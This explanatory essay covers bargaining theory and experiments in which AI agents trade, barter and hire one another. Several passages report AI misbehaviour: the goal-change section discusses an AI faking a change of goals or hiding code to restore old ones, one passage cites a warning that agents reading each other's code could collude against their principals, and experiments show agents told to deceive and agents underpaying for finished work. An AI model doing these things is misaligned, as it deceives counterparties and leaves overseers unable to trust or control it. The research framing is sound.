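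### Dividing 100 units of metal

Suppose a paperclip maker and a staple maker both claim the same 100 units of metal. Each wants to make as much of its own product as possible and doesn't care about the other's. If they can't agree, they will fight, which destroys 20 units and leaves each with 40. This outcome is their disagreement point, meaning what each gets without a deal.

Any split that gives both agents more than 40 units is better for both than fighting. To work out which split they should expect, Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, imagined two highly rational bargainers who are equally skilled and know each other's preferences. He assumed that they would never settle for a deal if another was better for both, and that they would gain equally if their positions were identical. He also assumed that taking away options they wouldn't have chosen makes no difference. Only one solution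 fits these assumptions for every bargaining problem, which is to choose the deal that maximises the product of the two gains:

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are the agents' utilities from the deal and d₁ and d₂ are their utilities at the disagreement point.

If the paperclip maker gets x units, the product is (x − 40)(60 − x), which is highest at x = 50. The agents split the metal equally, and each gains 10 units. If a fight would instead leave the paperclip maker with 50 units and the staple maker with 30, the split would be 60–40.

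This calculation doesn't depend on what the agents make. The staple maker would get the same 50 units if it carved statues of frogs instead. Counting staples in thousands rather than singly wouldn't change the result either, because it would multiply every product by the same number.

Nash's example was a swap between Bill and Jack, who have no money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill's utility rises by 12 and Jack's by 5, so the product of their gains is 60. Bill gives up the ball even though he loses 2 units of utility and Jack gains only 1. If Bill kept it, their gains would be 14 and 4, and the product would be only 56.

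Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, used different assumptions to derive a solution that gives both agents the same fraction of the most each could have gained. This also splits the metal equally in the earlier example, but the two solutions differ when the agents' utility functions have different shapes.

### Goals with different shapes

Now suppose that neither agent gets any metal without a deal, so both have a utility of zero at the disagreement point. If both still want as much metal as possible, they split it equally. But suppose the staple maker's utility is the square root of its metal, so that each extra unit is worth less to it than the last. If it gets y units, the product of the gains is

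(100 − y)√y,

which is highest when y is about 33. Compared with an equal split, the staple maker loses only 18% of its utility, while the paperclip maker gains a third. A square-root agent is also cautious about gambles, so it would rather accept a modest share than risk getting nothing. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution is kinder to it and gives it about 38 units.

If the staple maker needs only 10 units, Nash's solution gives it all 10 and gives the paperclip maker the other 90. An agent with a satiable goal is therefore easy to bargain with. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution would give the staple maker slightly less, about 9.1 units, because both agents have to fall short of their best result by the same proportion.

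With some goals, no split of the metal satisfies both agents. If each agent needs at least 60 units and has no use for less, they can still agree to toss a coin for all of it, which gives each a 50% chance of getting enough. Nash counted lotteries like this as possible deals.

The final case replaces the staple maker with an agent whose only aim is that no paperclips exist. Without a deal, nobody gets any metal, so there are no paperclips and this agent already has everything it wants. The paperclip maker can gain only by making paperclips, so no deal can benefit both agents. Nash's theory leaves out such cases.

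The result can change if the two would fight without a deal, leaving the paperclip maker with 40 units. If its opponent wants as few paperclips as possible, every paperclip is still a gain for one and an equal loss for the other, so there is nothing to negotiate. But if the opponent cares only about whether any paperclips exist, it is no worse off when the paperclip maker uses 100 units than when it uses 40. The two could then agree to toss a coin and let the paperclip maker use all the metal on heads and none on tails. The paperclip maker would get 50 units on average instead of 40, and its opponent would have a 50% chance of preventing all paperclips instead of no chance.

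### Patience

Nash's solution leaves out the negotiation itself. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, considered two players who take turns to propose a split until one accepts, when delay is costly to both. Suppose a share received one round later is worth only δ₁ times as much to the paperclip maker and δ₂ times as much to the staple maker. Let x be the fraction of the metal that the paperclip maker keeps when it proposes, and y the fraction that the staple maker keeps when it proposes. Each offers the other just enough to make waiting pointless:

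1 − x = δ₂y
1 − y = δ₁x

Solving these gives

x = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

If the paperclip maker proposes first and both discount factors are 0.9, it gets about 53 units. If the staple maker is less patient, with a factor of 0.8, the paperclip maker gets 71. If the staple maker is more patient, with a factor of 0.99, the paperclip maker gets only 9. In every case they agree in the first round, because both can work out what they would get by delaying.

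AI agents could exchange offers in milliseconds, so they would lose almost nothing by waiting another round. This removes the advantage of going first, and two equally patient agents then reach Nash's solution. If one agent is more patient, it still gets a larger share. For example, if the paperclip maker discounts the future at 20% a year and the staple maker at 10%, the staple maker gets about two thirds of the metal.

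The results are more extreme when each round has a fixed cost. Suppose a round of bargaining costs the paperclip maker 1 unit of metal and the staple maker 2. If the paperclip maker proposes first, it gets all 100 units. If the costs are swapped, it gets 1 unit. Real agents are unlikely to follow this logic exactly, since each would have to know the other's costs and trust the other's reasoning completely. The formula with discount factors also assumes a constant discount rate, which didn't fit GPT-4o's choices between sums of money at different dates.

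An agent indifferent to the future has a discount factor of zero, so it would accept almost any offer today and give up all of next year's metal for one more unit now. But it is a poor partner for any deal that takes time, because later rewards and punishments give it no reason to keep its word.

### Spite and absolute prohibitions

A spiteful agent wants others to do badly as well as wanting things for itself. Return to the case where a fight leaves each agent with 40 units, and suppose the staple maker loses half a point of utility for every unit the paperclip maker gets. If the paperclip maker gains g units from a deal, the staple maker gains 20 − g units of metal but loses g/2 points from spite. The product is

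g(20 − 1.5g),

which is highest when g is about 6.7. The paperclip maker ends up with about 47 units and the staple maker with 53, so mild spite earns the staple maker a slightly larger share. Stronger spite pushes its share towards 60, but some deal remains possible as long as it also wants metal. Under Nash's assumptions, then, an agent can benefit from being spiteful, or from convincing others that it is.

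Absolute prohibitions can limit bargaining or help it. Suppose 30 of the 100 units of metal lie under a forest and the staple maker refuses to mine there. If the rule covers only the staple maker's own conduct, it only excludes some deals. The paperclip maker could still mine the forest and leave the staple maker more of the other metal. Ord argues that people with strict moral rules can likewise find plenty of trades that don't break them. A strict rule against breaking promises helps bargaining because others can rely on it. By contrast, an agent that judges actions only by their results may conclude that it should cheat whenever it can do so without being punished or losing its reputation.

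Now suppose the staple maker wants to protect the forest from everyone, and no number of staples could compensate for losing it. Its preferences then violate continuity, which Nash's theory requires. They also make the staple maker easy to exploit. The paperclip maker could demand all 70 units outside the forest in return for leaving the trees alone, and the staple maker would agree if it had no other way to protect them.

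### Paying others to behave differently

An agent whose goal concerns other agents' behaviour can often get what it wants through moral trade, as the vegetarian did by giving up proprietary software. Agents can make such deals even when neither wants to help with the other's project. Suppose two agents each achieve 4 points by working alone on their own projects. If they team up on one project, they achieve 10 points on it and none on the other, so whichever agent gives up its project loses. Ord suggests they could alternate if the situation will recur. If it won't, they could toss a coin, which gives each an average of 5 points. They could also agree on one project and have its owner pay the other agent, which is usually better than the coin toss.

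In the 2000 and 2004 US presidential elections, thousands of people used websites to swap votes. In 2000, a Ralph Nader supporter in a closely contested state might vote for Al Gore in exchange for a Gore supporter in a safe state voting for Nader. Nader's national vote total stayed the same, which could have helped him qualify for federal funding, and Gore got a vote where it was more likely to matter. A federal appeals court later ruled that such swaps were legal.

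The hardest problem is knowing what the other side would have done without the deal. If the vegetarian's partner was about to give up meat anyway, she is giving up her software for nothing, and even he may not know what he would have done. This problem rarely arises at a greengrocer's, because the shop wouldn't have given its vegetables away. An independent tester could run a copy of an AI agent without the offer and see what it does, although the copy might behave differently if it recognises the test.

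Deals among many agents can be worth much more than deals between two. Suppose each agent has 10 units of metal. A unit that an agent spends on its own product is worth 1 point to that agent, and a unit that anyone spends on protecting forests is worth 0.3 points to every agent. If two agents spent everything on forests, each would get 6 points, less than the 10 it would get by spending on its own product. If ten agents did so, each would get 30. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* uses this kind of reasoning to argue that sharing power among more people increases the gains from trade, as long as they can coordinate. Coordination is difficult because an agent that breaks the agreement while the other nine keep it gets 37 points instead of 30. Forethought suggests taxation as a solution.

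### Merging into one agent

Some writers have proposed that AIs could combine their goals. LessWrong, a discussion site, calls this a "values handshake" and describes it as a proposed form of trade between superintelligences. It quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who imagined a paperclip AI made by humans meeting a thumbtack AI made by aliens. A war would be risky for both and use up their resources. They could instead adopt a shared goal, or build a successor with that goal and give it everything they own. They would then no longer need to guard against each other.

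The usual way to combine two goals is a weighted sum. If the successor values paperclips at w and staples at 1 − w, and each product takes the same amount of metal, it will use all 100 units for whichever has the higher weight. With equal weights, it is indifferent between all possible splits, but if staples take even slightly less metal, it will make only staples.

Maximising the product of the two goals would avoid this, but the successor would then turn down some gambles that both founders prefer. Suppose it can either make 50 units' worth of each good or toss a coin and make 110 units' worth of one. Both founders would prefer the coin toss, which gives each an average of 55. But multiplying the two amounts gives 2,500 for the equal split and zero for either result of the coin toss, so the successor chooses the equal split. An agent that obeys the axioms of expected utility and never turns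 down a gamble that both founders prefer has to maximise a weighted sum of the two goals.

The problem is much smaller when the founders' goals have diminishing returns. If each founder's utility is the square root of the metal used for its goal, a successor with equal weights splits the metal 50–50, and one with weights of two to one splits it 80–20. Founders with linear goals could toss a coin and build a successor with the winner's goal. The loser would want to back out, so both would have to hand over their metal before the toss.

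Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, pointed out a similar difficulty with all-or-nothing goals. One AI succeeds if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and another if at least 60% becomes staples. A successor with the sum of their goals will pursue whichever is more likely to succeed, even if the difference is tiny. The AI with the less likely goal can foresee this and will refuse to merge. Both might accept roughly a 50% chance each, but an agent that maximises expected utility can't prefer a random mixture of two options to both options. Dai concluded that we shouldn't expect AIs to stay within standard decision theory. Tossing a coin before building the successor avoids this problem, since the successor then has an ordinary goal.

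Different beliefs can also prevent a merger. In Dai's second example, two AIs find a locked safe. Each values the contents at 3 points and must spend a dollar, worth 2 points, to try a combination. Each is 90% sure of its own guess, but their guesses differ. Either AI alone would pay to try, since it expects to gain 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points for a dollar worth 2. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45% chance, making a try worth only 1.35 points, so it would leave the safe shut. Both AIs would therefore refuse to merge. They might agree to a successor that gives more weight to whichever founder's predictions come true, because each expects to be right.

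All these proposals assume that each AI can find out what the other wants. Developers can't simply read a current model's goals from its weights, so neither AI could easily check what it was merging with.

### Hidden values

Agents can miss good deals when each knows its own values but not the other's. Suppose the staple maker could sell a chip to the paperclip maker. The chip is worth $50 to the seller and $60 to the buyer, so a sale would gain them $10 in total. But the buyer has a reason to pretend the chip is worth only $45 to it, and the seller has a reason to pretend it is worth $65. If both do so, they won't make the sale.

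A buyer and seller could remove the reason to lie about their values, as a second-price auction does, by having the buyer pay the seller's stated value and the seller receive the buyer's. But if the seller values the item at $50 and the buyer values it at $60, the buyer pays $50 and the seller receives $60, so somebody else has to supply $10. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no set of rules can guarantee every worthwhile trade without outside money if the two values are independent, either value could be higher, and both parties are free to walk away.

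The loss from private information can be moderate. Suppose each agent's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. If they traded whenever the buyer's value was higher, the average gain would be $16.67. A fixed price of $50 achieves $12.50, or 75% of that. The best possible rules achieve about 84%, and under them the chip is sold only when the buyer values it at least $25 more than the seller does. McAfee (2007) showed in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* that the loss needn't exceed half the possible gains if the median buyer's value is above the median seller's cost.

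This theorem also depends on the agents' goals. Myerson and Satterthwaite assumed that an extra dollar is always worth the same to an agent. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2015) dropped this assumption and found that fully efficient trade is usually possible if the agents' utility functions don't depend too strongly on their private information.

AI agents might also avoid the problem by letting a program inspect them. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, suggest that AIs could submit their code to a program that reveals only their goals. For a sale, the program could reveal even less by reading how much each agent values the good and announcing only whether to trade and at what price. Neither agent would then learn exactly how far it could have pushed the other on price.

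### Programs that read each other's code

A deal that both agents want can still fail if each does better by breaking it. Suppose each gets 3 points if both keep the deal and 1 point if both break it. If only one breaks it, that agent gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In this situation, called the prisoner's dilemma, each agent does better by breaking the deal whatever the other does, so both end up with 1. Courts and reputations help people keep such deals, but two AIs that meet once may have neither.

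They may have another option if each can read the other's program before acting. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes several programs that use this ability. The simplest, CliqueBot, keeps the deal only if the other program's code exactly matches its own. Two CliqueBots cooperate, and a cheating program can't exploit either of them, but a single extra space in the other program's code makes CliqueBot refuse.

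FairBot is less strict. It keeps the deal if it can prove that the other program will keep it too. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. If there were a proof of the statement "both FairBots cooperate", each FairBot would find it and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The FairBots' proof system can verify this reasoning. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, whenever a system of this kind can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement. So a proof exists, and both FairBots find it and cooperate. A program that cheats can't exploit FairBot, provided that the proof system proves only true things about programs.

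The original FairBot may search for a proof forever. A later version considers only proofs up to a certain length, and two copies cooperate if the limit is high enough. Levine lists how high the limit must be as an open problem.

Another approach is for each program to run the other and copy what it does. To stop the two from simulating each other endlessly, each cooperates in a small share of cases without running the other. If that share is 5%, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 steps on average, but a program that defects can exploit the other 5% of the time.

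Reading arbitrary code is difficult in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. Analysing the code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code, and a later tournament provided a safe way to simulate opponents instead.

Language models are better at this. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked models to predict from code whether each of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time with comments and strategy names removed, and 84% with every name in the code scrambled. Strategies that made random choices were harder to predict.

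Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Before each match, a model could read its opponent's previous program and rewrite its own. Models told to deceive tried more often to exploit their opponents, and only they used feints, but they didn't score much higher than their opponents. This is encouraging, but reading the program from the last match is a weaker check than reading the one about to run. A 12% error rate would also be a serious problem if an agent could lose all its metal through a single mistake.

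A language model's weights are far harder to interpret than these programs. A principal could instead give control of the metal to a short program that others can read, and let the model negotiate only the terms. The program would release the metal when the other side's program was certain to do the same.

Levine warns that agents able to read each other could also collude against the people they work for without those people noticing.

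Principals can agree among themselves to limit the damage when their agents fail to reach a deal. Suppose a deadlock would lead to a fight that leaves each of two principals with 40 units. The principals agree to split 90 units equally instead, so each gets 45, and they instruct their agents to treat this split as they would have treated the fight. The agents then bargain just as before, so the principals don't need to predict what they will do. If the agents reach a deal, nothing changes, and if they don't, each principal gains 5 units. Levine describes work by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer on such arrangements, which they call safe Pareto improvements.

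### Changing goals to become a better partner

Miller and colleagues argue that an AI that others don't trust might decide to change its own goals, because other agents may respond to the change. A paperclip maker would judge any new goal by how many paperclips it leads to. Caring about something else would ordinarily lead to fewer, but if the staple maker will share its metal only with an agent that cares about staples, the paperclip maker may get more paperclips by starting to care about staples. This works only if the AI depends on how others treat it and they can observe at least part of its goal. An AI far stronger than everyone else would have no such reason to change.

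Promises are the clearest case. Suppose an AI offers Alice a reward for her help. Once she has helped, giving her the reward no longer benefits the AI. Alice foresees this and refuses. If the AI visibly gives itself a strong dislike of breaking promises, she can believe the offer, and both gain. Reputation can also make the offer believable, but Miller and colleagues think it may work less well for an AI that can rewrite itself. Such an AI could cheat and then change its goals to win back trust, so it has less to lose by cheating. And once others know that an AI could make itself honest, they may distrust it if it doesn't.

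Complete honesty can put an AI at a disadvantage, though. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave the castle alone if it knows the castle is strong, destroy it if it knows the castle is weak, and raid only the fields if it can't tell. An AI that can't lie will say its castle is strong whenever it is, so if it stays silent, the attacker knows the castle is weak. If the AI loses 100 when the castle is destroyed and 10 when the fields are raided, an honest AI loses 50 on average, while an AI that the attacker knows might lie loses only 10.

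An AI might also change its goals to drive a harder bargain. In another of their examples, two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that would hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80, but if both agents have this goal, both get nothing. This tactic also depends on the disagreement point, which is what each agent gets if there is no deal. In the metal example, the paperclip maker can get 40 units by fighting, so it would refuse a demand that left it with 20. The staple maker could therefore get at most just under 60 this way.

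An agent that agrees to change its goal can end up working against its original one. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker that form an alliance by adopting a shared goal, which gives equal weight to both products. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Under their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks they could make in peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so both agree. The former paperclip maker has made two voluntary changes and now wants to destroy paperclips. It could have protected itself by refusing any later change that was bad by its original goal, but then its ally would have had less reason to trust it.

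Other agents also have to worry that the change of goal isn't real. The paperclip maker does best if it convinces everyone that it has changed when it hasn't. It might also change sincerely but hide code that later restores the old goal. Miller and colleagues therefore expect AIs to look for evidence that is hard to fake, and to search themselves for such code that their earlier selves may have left behind.

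One argument is that intense competition might make AIs give up almost all of their original goals. Suppose AIs meet in pairs every day, and those that care more about treating partners well get better deals. If even a small disadvantage is fatal, each AI has to care about its partners as much as its most attractive competitor does, and the weight it puts on its original goal, such as making paperclips or staples, shrinks towards zero. The AIs could agree to limit how far they change, but each would be tempted to cheat. This prediction requires that all the AIs have the same technology and that none can survive being slightly less competitive than its neighbours. AIs that have resources to spare, or own something others can't copy, can keep more of their original goals.

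Today, a principal can change an agent's goals much more easily than the agent can change them itself. A company could instruct its negotiating agent to reject any offer below 80 units, or never to break a promise. But the other side usually can't see those instructions, so it has little reason to believe the agent is bound by them.

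## What has happened when AI agents traded with one another?

Since 2022, researchers have let AI agents trade fruit, coloured chips, second-hand goods and finished work. Some researchers told the agents to bargain and fixed the form of every offer, while others only gave the agents a way to hand things over. Language models have learned about trade from human writing, so their trading doesn't show that any intelligence would trade. The best evidence on that question comes from simpler agents that started with no knowledge.

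### Learning to barter from scratch

Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained groups of agents at the AI company DeepMind by reinforcement learning, which strengthens actions that lead to reward. The agents, each pursuing only its own reward, moved around a map of apple and banana trees. Half of them were good at picking apples and bad at picking bananas, but they received a reward of 8 for eating a banana and only 1 for eating an apple. For the other half, the fruits were reversed.

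At first the agents acted at random. They had to learn to pick fruit, keep some uneaten, find a partner and make an offer, such as two apples for one banana. They learned to trade quickly. Each agent soon picked almost only the fruit it was good at picking and ate almost only the other.

The researchers didn't reward the agents for trading, but they built the means of exchange. When two nearby agents had made compatible offers, the software swapped their fruit instantly, so neither could take the other's fruit and leave. When Johanson and colleagues replaced the offers with simple actions for dropping a fruit or giving it to a neighbour, the agents hardly tried these actions and soon stopped using them. Giving an apple away benefits an agent only if the neighbour has learned to give something back, and the neighbour can't learn that until somebody gives it an apple. Robbins thought that every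 market price depended on a legal order, and here the software supplied one.

Smaller changes to the rules also affected trade. When the software accepted only offers that matched exactly, four of 14 groups traded little or not at all, and prices often did not follow supply. Agents with an older learning algorithm never developed trade on the standard map, and many never learned to feed themselves.

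Under the standard rules, a fruit's price was higher where it was scarcer. Any price from three apples per banana to three bananas per apple would have left both sides better off than eating their own fruit, so the rewards didn't determine the price. Within that range, the agents settled on one for one when the two kinds of tree were equally common, and on three apples for two bananas when apple trees were twice as common. But when the researchers changed the reward for eating apples, the agents didn't respond as the theory of supply and demand predicts.

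Another map had one region rich in apples, one rich in bananas and a mixed region between them. When thick walls prevented trade between regions, a banana cost three apples in the apple-rich region, one in the mixed region and a third of an apple in the banana-rich region. When the agents could trade across thin walls, the prices at the two borders moved closer together. With no walls, a banana cost one apple everywhere.

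When the researchers also removed most of the trees from the middle region, some agents there became merchants, buying fruit at the border where it was cheap and reselling it at the other. In one run with a quarter of the usual trees, two banana growers that did this earned rewards of 1,289 and 1,185, while two that sold only their own bananas earned 941 and 927.

The agents also lost reward if they went too long without eating. When Johanson and colleagues removed this hunger penalty, trade almost disappeared. Without it, agents ate their fruit at once and mostly picked the kind they liked, so they had little to offer and never discovered that trade was better. Hunger wasn't necessary for trade, however. When the researchers made it impossible for agents to pick their preferred fruit, trade appeared without the penalty, only more slowly.

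### Swapping chips

Language models don't have to learn what an offer is, so researchers can test how well they bargain. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran games with three players and two, three or four colours of chip. Each player started with ten chips of each colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had a private value for every other colour, drawn at random between 10 cents and $1.

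The players started with identical sets of chips, so all the gains from trade came from differences in how much they valued each color. For example, if two players both valued a green chip at 50 cents, but one valued a blue chip at 20 cents and the other valued it at 90 cents, the first could trade a blue chip for the second's green one. The first would gain 30 cents and the second 40 cents. The instructions told the players to increase the value of their chips and limited them to nine offers per game.

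Qian and colleagues compared each group's gains with the most that a planner who knew every value could have achieved without making anyone worse off. Agents programmed specially for the game reached 74–80% of this maximum. People and OpenAI's GPT-4o both reached 54–69%, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 42–45%. Each game included only people or only one type of agent.

The specially programmed agents were Bayesian. They assigned probabilities to how much the other players valued their chips and updated these after every move. For example, if a player refused to give a blue chip for a green one, they ruled out that it valued blue at less than 50 cents. They then made the offer with the highest expected gain, taking into account the chance of refusal. But they knew the rules and the range of possible values exactly, so their success shows how much could be gained in this game, but not how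 well they would do in an ordinary market.

GPT-4o and the human players did about equally well but traded differently. People tended to offer one chip for one chip. GPT-4o often offered more chips than it asked for, and some of its offers would have left it worse off. Other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted these offers, so the group still gained. The same generosity could hurt GPT-4o against the Bayesian agents, which asked for more chips than they gave even though their offers were often refused.

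Both language models date from 2024, and newer models have since replaced them and most of the models in the experiments that follow. Newer models weren't always better at this game. Qian and colleagues also tried Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, but neither could reliably propose a valid trade.

### Bargaining with hidden information

In Liang and Xu (2026), *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, a buyer and a seller negotiated in words over how much the buyer would order and how much it would pay. The buyer had private information about demand for the product. Nash's solution assumes that bargainers know each other's preferences, so Liang and Xu used a different benchmark, an equilibrium in which each side draws correct conclusions from the other's offers.

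Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time, and the deals captured 95.4% of the possible gains before accounting for delay. But the agents took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium. At the rates of impatience they assumed, this delay wasted 21–34% of the possible gains. The loss would be much smaller for agents that exchange offers in seconds and have no deadline.

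The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and 0.0% for the strongest. Gode and Sunder's random traders did well in a double auction as long as they never traded at a loss, and on this evidence the strongest models meet that condition. A principal using a cheaper model can add a simple program that checks each contract for a loss before the agent signs.

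The prompt also set how patient each agent should be, and each agent knew the other's setting. These settings accounted for 90% of the variation that the experiment could explain in how the agents split the gains. This fits Rubinstein's theory, in which the split depends on patience. A principal can therefore instruct its agent to bargain as if the principal were more or less patient than it really is. The best setting varied with the model and with whether it was buying or selling.

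A seller with several possible buyers also has to decide whom to talk to. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave a seller a limited number of messages to divide among buyers with hidden budgets. Suppose three buyers open with bids of $60, $55 and $50, but their budgets are $65, $70 and $100. A seller that sends all its messages to the first buyer can get at most $65. Leading general-purpose models tended to concentrate on the highest current bidder instead of finding out what the others could pay. A model that the researchers trained on the profit from its deals learned to question more buyers and earned substantially more.

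In both studies, researchers told the agents to bargain and assigned them their payoffs. The agents competed for shares of one contract or for the sale of one product, and no real person gained or lost anything.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real goods and real owners. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 employees at its San Francisco office and gave each a $100 budget. Its model Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for 69 Claude agents.

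The agents then traded for a week in a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Software gave them turns in random order to list an item, make an offer or close a deal. They haggled in ordinary language, and no agent could check with its owner before agreeing. Afterwards, the employees met and handed over the goods.

The agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items. Buyers paid just over $4,000 in total, which does not measure the gains from trade. Participants rated the fairness of their deals at around 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides and either end meant unfair to one side. About 46% said they would pay for such a service.

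Anthropic had instructed the agents to trade, and the agents' goals came from the employees. The goods were scarce in that there was only one of each, but many sellers had no further use for theirs. One employee's agent gave another employee a day with her dog for free.

The agents could serve those goals only as well as they understood them. One employee's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned. The agent had judged his taste correctly but didn't know he had no use for a second one.

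#### Stronger and weaker agents

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, but only one led to real exchanges. In that copy and one other, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the remaining two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Running several copies let Anthropic compare the prices that different agents got for the same item.

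On average, Opus agents sold an item for $2.68 more than Haiku agents did and bought one for $2.45 less. These differences are substantial given that the mean price was about $20 and the median was $12. Opus agents also completed about two more deals per person. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the selling agent and $38 when Haiku was.

Instructions made less difference than the choice of model. Participants who told their agents to bargain aggressively sold their items for about $6 more, but mainly because they had set higher asking prices. After accounting for this, Anthropic found no significant effect on sale prices, and buyers who gave the same instruction didn't pay less.

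People with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage, which was a few dollars per item. On average, participants rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Anthropic also showed participants their results from all four markets without revealing which model had represented them. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku one. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. Some people may have preferred the Haiku result because they liked the items better.

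The participants were volunteers who worked together, and they had little reason to exploit each other. All the agents also came from one company. Liang and Xu likewise found that among models from the same company, the stronger one tended to get the better deal, but this didn't hold between companies. Alibaba's strongest Qwen model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other companies' models, making it the weakest seller of the three flagships. So a principal can't assume that a generally more capable model will negotiate better.

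### A market for work

Agents can also trade services. In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) built a market in which 25 agents hired each other to do tasks such as editing documents and analysing data. Five agents ran on each of five models, including DeepSeek v3.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano. The five agents on each model had different skills, such as coding or finance.

In every round, each agent received tasks from a simulated principal and had to hire another agent to do them. The rules forced the agents to trade but let them choose their partners, their bids, how to do the work and how much to pay for it. Each agent tried to increase its own balance. The scarce resources were suitable skills and the money to pay for computing. Every six rounds, the software removed the poorest agent and copied the richest.

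The reward for a task depended on what a reference model would normally spend on it. For a batch of ten similar tasks, it was

R = 10 × 5c/s,

where c is the reference model's cost per task and s is the success rate. If the reference model spends 2 cents per task and succeeds half the time, the batch is worth $2. An agent with the right skill might do each task for 1 cent and spend only 10 cents on the batch, plus the cost of thinking about bids and payments. That extra cost was large enough to make contracts for a single task unprofitable, which is why the market traded batches. It is an example of Coase's point that using a market has costs of its own.

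Liu and colleagues compared this market with one in which every agent did its own tasks. Trade raised the gain per completed task by 58% and the gain per dollar of compute by 55%. Wealth was also somewhat more equal. The Gini index, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 when one agent owns everything, was 0.33 with trade and 0.42 without. Comparative advantage could explain much of the gain, since agents with different skills no longer had to do everything themselves. But the comparison covers only completed tasks, so it doesn't count the losses from tasks that had to wait for a bidder.

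The agents began to specialise over the 24 rounds, though nobody had assigned them roles. Agents running on some models increasingly worked for others, while agents running on different models mostly hired. Agents also often hired each other. If they had picked partners at random, about 8% of hiring links would have been reciprocated, but the actual share was far higher for every model.

#### Underpayment

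The main difficulty was payment. After seeing the finished work, the hiring agent had to pay at least half the agreed price but could decide whether to pay the rest. An agent that had agreed to pay $1 could therefore keep 50 cents, however good the work was. If it cared only about money and expected no further dealings, it would always keep the 50 cents.

The agents paid at least 95% of the agreed price for 86% of the work that met an objective standard, and underpaid for the rest. Some of the underpayment may have been honest error, because the agents were poor judges of middling work. For tasks that scored above zero but below half marks, the correlation between quality and payment was only 0.16.

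Agents could see each other's payment records, and those that paid more of what they owed tended to end up richer, with a correlation of 0.44. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the market punishes agents that underpay, but richer agents may also have found it easier to pay in full. Instructing agents to be honest or collaborative didn't consistently reduce underpayment.

Other rule changes had unwelcome effects. When agents could see which model their partners ran on, trade between different models fell sharply, with no expected improvement in the quality of work. Replacing poor agents six times as fast reduced both quality and wealth, possibly because an agent that may soon be replaced has less to gain from a good reputation, though the faster replacement also disrupted the market in other ways.

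### When nobody tells the agents to trade

In Pasichnyk (2026), *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, trade was only one of several things an agent could do. Sixteen agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved around a grid where they could gather food, rest, attack or propose a swap. Every agent had to use up a fixed amount of food each turn and died when it ran out. The prompt gave no advice on strategy. Pasichnyk raised the food requirement to see how scarcity affected trade, with these results:

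| Food needed per turn | Trades | Turns played | Trades per 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (first run) | 11 | 60 | 1.8 |
| 2 (second run) | 12 | 60 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 12 | 60 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 29 | 60 | 4.8 |
| 6 | 16 | 58 | 2.8 |
| 7 | 8 | 20 | 4.0 |

Pasichnyk concluded that trade peaks at a medium level of scarcity, where the total number of trades was highest. But the harshest game was short because most of its agents soon died, and per turn they traded about twice as often as agents in the easiest games. Most scarcity levels were run only once, all with the same old model, so the results suggest that scarcity can encourage trade but don't establish how the amount of trade changes with scarcity. Even the easiest games in the table didn't test abundance, since at most four of the 16 agents survived.

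Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, came closer to removing scarcity. They ran 24 simulated worlds, each with six agents running on either a GPT or a DeepSeek model. An agent started with 38 units of energy, lost three a day plus a little for each use of its model, and dropped out when its energy ran out. It could earn more energy by solving one of the three cybersecurity puzzles that arrived each day. The agents could talk, vote and transfer energy, but they had no instructions to trade. In most of the worlds, they elected a leader who assigned the puzzles.

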